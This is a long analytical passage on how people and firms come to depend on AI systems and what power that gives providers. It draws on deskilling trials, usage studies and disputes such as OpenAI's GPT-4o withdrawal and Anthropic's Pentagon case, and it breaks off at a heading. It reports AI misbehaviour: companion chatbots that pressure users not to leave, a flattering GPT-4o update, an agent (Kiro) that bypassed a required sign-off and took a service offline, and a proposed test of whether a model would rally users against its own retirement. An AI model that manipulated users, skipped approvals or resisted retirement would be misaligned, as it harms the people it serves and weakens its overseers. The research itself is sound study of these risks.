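Users may not notice the effect on their own abilities. The Turkish students who copied from GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that even high achievers were too optimistic about their learning. In the disc game, players who had used AI rated their success in the rounds without it more highly than players who had never had it. In bargaining, such people would resemble the managers who overrated their old spreadsheets and discovered the mistake on payday. The programmers seem to have judged themselves more accurately, since those who had used AI reported learning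 less.

### When a companion app resists a goodbye

Nobody tried to stop the participants in these trials from leaving. Companion apps, whose chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support, sometimes try to keep users from ending a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often the apps do this and whether it works.

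The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each reply put emotional pressure on the user. Across five of the apps, 37.4% did. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies, so companion apps can evidently work without them.

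The 37.4% figure weights the five apps equally, although some have many more users than others. It also applies only when people say goodbye, which users did in roughly 12% to 23% of the conversations the researchers examined.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and got either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the apps. They could end the conversation by clicking a button or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

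| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Time stayed, in seconds | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user would miss | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Refuses to let the user go | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
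| Suggests that leaving would hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The most effective one was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." De Freitas and colleagues write that manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the multiple is large mainly because people who got a neutral goodbye wrote hardly anything more. The most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half to the conversation.

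Participants' questionnaire answers suggested that they stayed after the hint about one more thing because they were curious, not because they were enjoying themselves. The other replies led people to write back but not to stay longer, and the answers there pointed to anger. Guilt played no detectable part. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about 75% of these, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely. One participant reassured a chatbot that said it feared being alone, telling it, "You take care of yourself too."

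Readers most resented the possessive and needy replies. When Jessie described grabbing the user by the arm, or begged the user to stay because it existed only for them, readers were more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and say that the company deserved to be sued. The hint about one more thing raised none of these ratings above those for the neutral goodbye, although readers considered it more manipulative. A company that relied on complaints to find harmful messages would therefore probably miss the one that held people longest. But these readers were imagining how they would react, and actual users might tolerate more or less than they predicted.

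The companies behind most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extra purchases, so they have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether designers wrote the manipulation into the apps' instructions or it came from the models' training, and the audit gives no evidence that a chatbot wanted company.

### Alternatives and motivation

The removal trials mainly concern one of Emerson's two variables, alternatives, because a person's own skill is one alternative to the assistant. Suppose the firm has kept its bookkeepers, whose work is worth 70 a year, and lack of practice reduces the value of their work by 17%, the size of the loss on the Turkish exam. The firm's alternative is then worth about 58, and with an equal split the provider's price rises from 15 to 21. This calculation only illustrates how a modest loss of skill could change a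 price, because an exam mark doesn't measure the value of bookkeeping.

Giving up has a less obvious effect on dependence. Someone who skips a fraction problem no longer wants the answer, so by Emerson's reasoning that person depends less on whoever could supply it. But the firm cannot skip its payroll, and if its employees abandon difficult accounts sooner than they used to, its alternative to the assistant loses value even if they are as able as before. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who get answers within seconds come to expect all work to go that fast, which makes working alone feel harder.

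Shen and Tamkin ran into a similar reluctance while preparing their study. In two early pilots, 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after explicit warnings. Recruiting from another platform and recording screens solved the problem. The participants may have used AI only to finish a paid job quickly, not because they were unable to do the tasks without it.

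The companion experiments concern what people want rather than what they need, since participants had chatted with Jessie for only 15 minutes and could hardly have needed it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,160 people, the hint about one more thing worked as well after 5 minutes of chatting as after 15, so the effect did not require a long attachment.

Even so, the hint created a very small dependence, because the user now wanted to know something that only Jessie could tell them and had to stay to hear it. Falcone and Castelfranchi list this as one of the ways to gain influence. By contrast, people answered the needy and possessive replies out of politeness or annoyance, neither of which made them need the app more. If those replies also made users want to quit, they may have reduced the company's power over them in the long run.

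### What short trials leave out

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the assistant, so they do not know whether the effect lasts until the next day. It might disappear after a few hours of practice or grow with daily use. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. After students took up AI, they finished their homework in 30% less time and their homework scores rose by 18%, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

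A one-afternoon trial would have missed most of that delay. But Strömberg and colleagues compared students who started using AI at different times, rather than deciding who used it. This removes fixed differences between students, but a student might turn to AI just when losing interest in school. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports reduced learning over eleven quarters on a commercial mathematics platform, also without random assignment.

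Results from students may not apply to a whole profession, since experienced workers have more skill to lose and more colleagues to ask. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites, with caution, an observational study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI detected growths in 22.4% of cases after AI was introduced, down from 28.4% before.

The removal trials showed that people did worse without the assistant, but they did not measure what people would have conceded to keep it, which matters most for the question of power. With a small change to their design, Liu and colleagues could pay for correct answers and, before the last three problems, ask participants how much of their pay they would give up for the assistant. If those who had used it offered more than those who had never had it, and could solve fewer problems alone, this would connect lost practice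 to a concession. In the companion experiments, users conceded only a minute or so of their time.

### Calculators, autopilots and rented assistants

People have long let tools replace some of their skills, and many would say they are better off for it. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which freed professionals from raw calculation to concentrate on better bookkeeping and tax strategies. A bookkeeper who can no longer do long division is not obviously in anyone's power. If AI assistants are another such tool, a lower score on fractions may not matter much.

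Liu and colleagues reply that people need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, even if a calculator can do the sums. This is a good reason to worry about schools, but it does not explain why anyone would gain power over the student.

When people lose a skill by relying on a tool, the tool's maker gains more power over them if the maker still controls the tool. A pocket calculator keeps working if its manufacturer raises prices or goes bankrupt, and a replacement from another manufacturer costs little. An assistant that runs on a provider's computers works only as long as the provider allows, as users of GPT-4o found when OpenAI withdrew it.

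This difference does not neatly separate AI from earlier tools. Drivers rely on GPS satellites operated by the United States government, and many firms rent their accounting software by the month. But a model that a firm runs on its own computers is much like the calculator. A firm that can easily switch to another supplier's assistant does not need to recover any skills either. Its own skills matter when switching is expensive, or when all the available assistants fail or become more expensive at once.

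People have also sometimes chosen to maintain a skill that a tool could replace. Bastani and colleagues cite the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, which recommended that pilots minimise their use of autopilot so that they could still fly when it failed. This advice made sense without any manufacturer threatening to withdraw the autopilot.

Calculators are also easier to trust over time, because one that added correctly last year will almost certainly do so today. A provider can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, and someone then has to check whether the new one still does the work properly. Anthropic says one reason it studied programmers' skills is that people are needed who can catch errors, and finding errors was the skill in which programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind those who hadn't. If the same happens in bookkeeping, a firm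 could keep paying full price for a service that has become worse, because nobody there can tell.

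## Records of use: how far people and firms already rely on AI systems

Most volunteers in the removal trials had used their assistant for no more than an hour or two before losing it. Records of everyday use cover far more people over longer periods. They include chat logs, hospital data, programmers' output and the figures that AI companies publish about themselves. Hardly any of these records were collected to measure dependence, so drawing conclusions about it from them takes some care.

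### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed those with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

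One scale covers reliance and dependency together. At the mild level, people check with the AI out of habit or feel uneasy without it, but they cope. At the moderate level they struggle to function without it, and at the severe level they cannot function at all. A user who tells Claude "I can't get through my day without you" would count as severe. Only the moderate and severe levels describe dependence rather than frequent use.

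Another scale, authority projection, rates how people regard the AI's judgment. In mild cases they treat it as the expert on some subject. In moderate cases they regularly place its judgment above their own, and in severe cases they submit to it as they might to a master or a god. A third scale rates how much people leave personal decisions and actions to the AI, for example by asking it to write every message to a partner.

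Anthropic gives approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Leaving decisions and actions to the AI | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Oddly, severe authority projection is more than twice as common as the moderate kind. Misclassification explains some of this, because Opus also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master". On a test set, over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, since a moderate case rated as severe would pass. The rates are therefore better read as orders of magnitude than as exact figures.

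Even a low rate of severe dependency can mean many people. The researchers imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which they consider a conservative figure. If 1 in 2,500 showed severe dependency, that would be 40,000 conversations a day. The number of people would be smaller, because someone who can't get through the day without the chatbot probably starts several conversations. But the classifier would miss the conversations in which that person doesn't mention the dependency, and there may be many of these.

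The study also gives some information about users' alternatives, which matter as much as need in Emerson's theory. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependency, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. Family, friends or therapists were absent or estranged, or the user had rejected them. Most of the other users had some support but felt that it left gaps. Users who had rejected therapy may still have been able to go back to it, so they may have had more alternatives than they thought.

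This study would not include the bookkeeping firm. The sample contains only consumer conversations, and the first filter removes the kind of technical work that firms give to agents. Software development alone made up about 40% of the traffic. The rates therefore describe people who rely on a chatbot in their personal lives, and they give almost no evidence of how many firms could still run their payroll without an agent.

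### Ratings, trends and signs of action

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, the researchers studied changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of dependency, vulnerability and the other aggravating conditions also became more common overall.

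The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, so the releases can't be the whole explanation. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or the models may have made fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people rated technical conversations and personal ones made up more of the sample. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

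Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more thumbs up than average. If companies train their models on such ratings, the training might reward answers that encourage people to hand over their judgment. To test this, the researchers generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial conversations that invited such answers, then picked the replies preferred by a scoring model of the kind used in training. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The scoring model therefore did not make the problem worse, but training with it would not have solved it either.

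Some users apparently acted on what Claude told them. About 1 in 2,100 of the December conversations (0.048%) showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In about 1 in 5,600 others (0.018%), users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it immediately, and a typical remark was "I should have listened to my own intuition."

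These are minimum figures for harm, because people who regret a message may never return to the conversation to say so. They also leave out everyone who followed Claude's advice and was happy with the result. People can also act on advice without depending on its source. A user who sends Claude's version of a difficult message might have sent a friend's version if Claude had been unavailable.

Conversation logs cannot show what people would have done without the AI. Someone who writes that they cannot cope without Claude might manage reasonably well for a week without it, while a user who has never thought about it might be helpless. The logs come closer to recording how dependent people believe they are. Finding out what people actually need requires records of what happens when the AI is unavailable.

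### Colonoscopies without AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen during a bowel examination. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the software ran on some days and not on others. The researchers could therefore compare examinations without AI from the three months before its introduction with those from about three months afterwards.

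The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

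However, the centres also became busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and they used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that busier doctors may have had less time for each patient or been more tired. He also doubted that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may only have changed their habits.

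One of the study's figures supports this caution. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. A loss of unaided skill would not obviously explain a decline in examinations where the AI was helping. A change in the patients or the workload would explain a decline both with and without the AI, although this smaller difference could also be due to chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates saw large falls, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck.

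Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation in a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has the same title as the study. They suggest that doctors who can count on the software to spot growths turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing parts of the bowel that are hard to see. This "skill reallocation" need not do harm as long as the hospital makes sure somebody can still do the work when the software fails. Replying to these and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for trials to find out whether the effect was real.

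A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
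|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the beginning, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are also consistent with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had gained a lot of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, so by its account the question is still far from settled.

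Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI only on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. People may pay less attention while they are used to having help, and recover once they know it is gone. If so, a hospital would suffer more from a sudden outage than from a planned and permanent withdrawal. The bargaining models similarly distinguish between what a party has during a dispute and what it can get after leaving for good. A hospital whose doctors needed a month to readjust would be in a weak position for that month.

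### When ChatGPT was unavailable

A ban takes a tool away from people whether or not they were ready to give it up, so researchers can compare them with similar people elsewhere. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. They compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries, using the hourly activity of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by around 50% during the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

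Half is a surprisingly large share for a tool only a few months old. Some of it may be time that people spent looking for ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the use of tools for bypassing censorship rose significantly, and they attribute the temporary disruption to this adjustment. The programmers may therefore have recovered by going back to working without ChatGPT or by regaining access to it. If they regained access, they could have been as dependent on it as before, but the ban gave the government little power over them because they could easily evade it.

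*Beyond Code* (2025) grouped GitHub users affected by a temporary ChatGPT ban according to how long they had been on the site. Novices' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. Intermediate and advanced users showed no significant change. That result is hard to reconcile with a halving of output among professionals, although a two-day drop might not show up in an average over the whole ban.

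The novices' loss fits the idea that people with little skill of their own have the worst alternative to an assistant. But if the loss of ChatGPT had been the only cause, their productivity should have recovered when access returned. *Beyond Code* attributes the slow recovery to a lasting disruption of their working routines. Novices in the two groups of countries might also have developed differently for reasons unrelated to the ban. A firm that lost an agent with access to its accounts and its bank would have more to replace than these programmers, who lost a chatbot that answered questions.

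### Laboratories that use their own agents

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work. The 26% figure is for August 2026 and comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models.

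Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude to programmers, so a high share also serves as advertising. Outsiders could not check the figures without access to the company's codebase and ratings. Even if the figures are accurate, they measure how much work Claude does rather than how much Anthropic depends on Claude to do it.

How much a team would lose without an AI agent depends on more than the agent's share of the work. Suppose a team accepts 100 changes to its software each week and an agent writes 80 of them. If the agent disappeared, the engineers who used to review its work could write code themselves and skip the least useful changes, and might manage 60 a week. If nobody understood the code the agent had written over the past year, they might manage only 10. If they could switch to another company's agent within a day, they would lose almost nothing.

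Anthropic also differs from the bookkeeping firm because it is its own provider, so no other AI company can pressure it by withdrawing Claude. If its engineers could no longer work without Claude, power would go to the people inside the company who control access to the model, or to Claude itself if it were ever able and inclined to withhold its work. The training and testing pauses that AI laboratories ordered in 2026 might have been a chance to see how well their staff could work without agents.

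### What to measure instead

Measuring how much a firm depends on an agent requires knowing how long the firm would take to recover from losing the agent, how much it would lose in the meantime, and how good its next-best option would be once in place. Together these determine the value of the firm's alternative, which the bargaining examples assumed.

After the bookkeeping firm let its bookkeepers go, its alternative to the agent was worth 20 a year. This could be the case if the firm needed 30 weeks to find and train new bookkeepers and got nothing of value during that time. Their work would then be worth 70 a year after wages, or 28 for the remaining 20 weeks of a 50-week working year, and subtracting a recruitment cost of 8 would leave 20. The agent's work is worth 100, which is 80 more than the alternative, so the provider can charge 40 if it and the firm split the gain equally.

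| The firm's situation | Value of its alternative in the first year | Provider's price |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 40 |
| It recovers in 10 weeks instead of 30 | 48 | 26 |
| It keeps a quarter of the agent's value while recovering | 35 | 32.5 |
| The replacement is worth 90 a year instead of 70 | 28 | 36 |

In this example, faster recovery helps the firm most. Written instructions and a readable copy of its ledger might speed recovery, and neither would change the share of the bookkeeping that the agent does.

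Public accident records include some recovery times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 incidents involving AI agents. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro bypassed a required sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The customers who lost the service had never used Kiro, so a survey of Kiro's users would have missed them. But Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely describe an agent's setup consistently, including which actions needed approval. Such records also omit agents that have never failed, even though their users may have had the least reason to keep an alternative.

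A firm can get better data by switching the agent off on purpose. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work without AI and keep separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. The bookkeeping firm could run one month's payroll without its agent, keeping the agent ready in case wages were about to go unpaid. It would learn how many days the work took, how many errors it contained and what outside help cost. A drill at one firm would still understate the disruption from a failure that hit thousands of firms at once.

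If the managers write down their predictions before the drill, they will also find out whether they have been overestimating or underestimating their dependence.

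## Case reports: when a provider changed or withdrew what others relied on

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and the US government changed or withdrew models that people were using. Unlike a firm that switches its agent off for a drill, the customers could not choose when this happened or switch the model back on. The disputes took place partly in public, so outsiders can see who needed whom, what each side wanted and who gave way.

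### GPT-4o and the people who wanted it back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without warning users, removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. Some users had talked to GPT-4o almost every day and found its replacement cold, while others had built working routines around GPT-4o. Many complained online, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

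Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems not to have expected this. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post in which he wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. He also admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake.

How much users depended on OpenAI varied with what they wanted. Those who wanted a capable assistant could use GPT-5 or switch to Google or Anthropic, but those who wanted GPT-4o's manner could get it only from OpenAI, which had never released the model for others to run. OpenAI in turn needed subscribers. Losing any one of them would have mattered little, but OpenAI could not ignore thousands who complained at once. These users were hardly a coalition in Emerson's sense, since nobody negotiated for them, but they had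 a similar effect.

OpenAI did not ask its users for anything when it removed GPT-4o. It still gained from their dependence when it brought the model back, because people on the free plan now had to subscribe to use it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates the model's popularity among subscribers, since free users could not choose it. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The remaining GPT-4o users may have relied on it as much as ever, but OpenAI had less need to keep them because most subscribers had moved to newer models.

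### A one-sided power to revise a relationship

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that companies have a special kind of power over people who treat an AI as a companion. A company can change how the AI behaves towards them from outside the conversation, where they cannot hold it to account. In one of Lange's examples, Luka removed sexually explicit roleplay from its app Replika in February 2023. Users returned to companions they had known for months or years and found them "cold" and "distant". In another, an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and OpenAI reversed it within days.

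According to Lange, friendships differ from relationships with AI companions in three ways. What each friend contributes comes from that friend, no outsider can change at will how either of them behaves, and no outsider can replace one of them while the friendship formally continues. Lange considers the objection that a nanny's relationship with a child also involves a third party, the parents. But parents can only set the nanny's duties and hours, or dismiss her. If they dislike her temperament, they have to hire somebody else.

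Lange thinks holding such power is sometimes acceptable, since novelists have it over characters that readers love. A company does wrong, in Lange's view, when it designs a product to encourage expectations people have of a friend, such as commitment, that the product's structure cannot support. Lange compares this to a financial firm that scripts its advisers' warmth towards clients and cannot escape its obligations by pointing to a disclaimer in the contract. Even if users know they are talking to an AI, Lange argues, the company designed the product so that this knowledge would not govern how they respond.

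Lange considers this a weighty reason against such designs, but one that other considerations can outweigh. It applies less strongly to general assistants such as ChatGPT, whose makers knowingly allow some people to use them as companions. It does not apply to a companion that someone runs and controls on their own computer, because no company can revise it.

Lange's argument helps explain why users felt betrayed rather than inconvenienced, but it does not measure how much a company can get from them. Luka could rewrite a devoted user's companion as easily as a new user's, yet only the devoted user would pay much to get the old one back. Emerson's notion of dependence accounts for this difference.

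The provider's power over users is also less one-sided outside the conversation. GPT-4o's users could not hold anyone in the chat accountable for its removal, but as customers they got OpenAI to reverse it. Lange would call the reversal another product decision rather than a reconciliation. That seems right, although many users would have settled for having the model back. The retirement in February fits Lange's account better, because users had no effective way to prevent it.

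### Whether attachment protected the model

Users' attachment to GPT-4o kept it in ChatGPT about six months longer than OpenAI had intended. Users chose to protest, and OpenAI gave way because it wanted to keep them as customers. This does not mean that GPT-4o had power over anyone. It had no part in these decisions, just as an old theatre has no part when people who love it save it from demolition.

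The model would have held power if it had made its help or affection conditional on users' support, but there is no good public evidence that it did. To test for this, researchers could tell a companion model that its maker plans to retire it, and compare its conversations with those of a copy that has not been told. If only the informed copy asked users to object, or grew more affectionate as its retirement date approached, this would suggest it was using their attachment to stay in service.

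Users' attachment could also favour some models over others even if no model tries to survive. If a company keeps the models whose withdrawal people protest, and trains their successors on users' ratings, later models may become better at inspiring attachment. OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 shows that a model's manner can drift in this direction, although the company decided it had gone too far.

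### Coding tools that depended on a competitor

Windsurf and Cursor are programs for writing code with AI, and both offered their customers models from several companies. Some of these companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also sell their own coding tools, so they both supplied Windsurf and Cursor and competed with them.

In June 2025, while the press was reporting that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf looked for capacity from other suppliers, let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount.

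OpenAI's purchase then fell through. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* mentions that Google hired Windsurf's top executives that July in a $2.4 billion licensing deal, after which another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude under the new owner. Anthropic had objected to the prospective buyer and does not seem to have been seeking a higher price, so Windsurf probably could not have offered anything as a customer to change Anthropic's mind.

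In August 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker. On 28 August, OpenAI published *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, announcing that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposing 12 November as the last day. Until then, Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it already had but get no new ones. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX.

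The contract let OpenAI cancel only within a limited time after a change of ownership. If it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it would have lost this right. So OpenAI may have given notice partly to keep the option of leaving while the two companies talked, though it presented the notice as a decision to cancel.

Cursor had good alternatives. Its co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power for Claude in Cursor. Musk responded, "I couldn't care less," according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026). Truell and Musk had reason to play down how much they needed OpenAI, because Cursor was trying to negotiate with it. But Truell said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral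 infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026).

The cutoff could hurt developers who preferred OpenAI's models more than it hurt Cursor as a whole. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that these developers could connect Cursor to their own OpenAI account, but they would have to pay separately and could not use the connection for autocomplete or background agents. They could also install OpenAI's own coding extension inside Cursor. OpenAI could therefore have gained some direct customers from the cutoff, as well as any protection against misuse.

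OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their output. In return, Grok Build gets the GPT-6 models, including Astra, the most advanced.

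OpenAI thus got at least some of the assurances it had lacked, and SpaceX got better models than it had before. The companies kept the financial terms secret and gave few details of the protections, so outsiders cannot tell who conceded more. Clubic reports speculation, unconfirmed by either company, that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI.

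### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

An ordinary customer who dislikes a provider's terms can switch to another provider. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, can also stop its other suppliers from using that provider in their work for the department.

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense. Its terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and the two sides failed to agree. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation the Department made official in early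 March. Defence contractors then had to certify that they did not use Claude in their military work (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

The Department could not drop Claude immediately. Hegseth allowed up to six months for the transition, even though he was calling Anthropic a security risk. Other companies were ready to take Anthropic's place, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Department's classified systems. In late September, almost seven months after the order, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) described the removal of Claude as ongoing. Replacing Claude may have been harder than Hegseth expected, though the lawsuits may also have caused some delay.

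Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the broader ban on Claude while the case went on, and in August she ruled against the government. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she considered the designation unlawful retaliation. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government.

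In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused in the spring to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it ruled for the Department by two votes to one. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on a conservative website, explains that the law in the California case is mainly about adversaries who might sabotage government systems, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of the technology. The Department therefore did not have to show that Anthropic meant harm.

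Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" in ways that would keep it from doing work the Department considered necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought they made no difference. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review. Other federal agencies could still use Claude.

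The majority's reasoning resembles Emerson's view that power exists whether or not anyone uses it. In the majority's view, Anthropic could change a model that the Department relied on, and the Department did not have to wait for such a change before acting. By the same logic, many AI providers would be a risk to customers who cannot run the model themselves. But the majority also had more specific evidence, including restrictions that Anthropic openly built into Claude.

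PJ Media adds that, according to the court record, Claude had refused some government requests, including some about threat assessments and classified documents. Nothing suggests that the refusals came with any demands, so they were not an attempt by Claude to exploit the Department's dependence. The Department blamed Anthropic, which had trained the model and set the terms.

Neither side got what it had demanded. Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost the Department's business and some of its contractors'. The Department escaped the restrictions only by giving up Claude, and OpenAI gained a customer.

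By restricting its contractors, the Department also reduced Anthropic's other sources of income. Emerson expected weaker parties to need a coalition to cut off a stronger party's alternatives, but the Department could do it by order. Anthropic still did not give way, perhaps because it had many customers who did no military work, or because it cared more about its own restrictions than the money.

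### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

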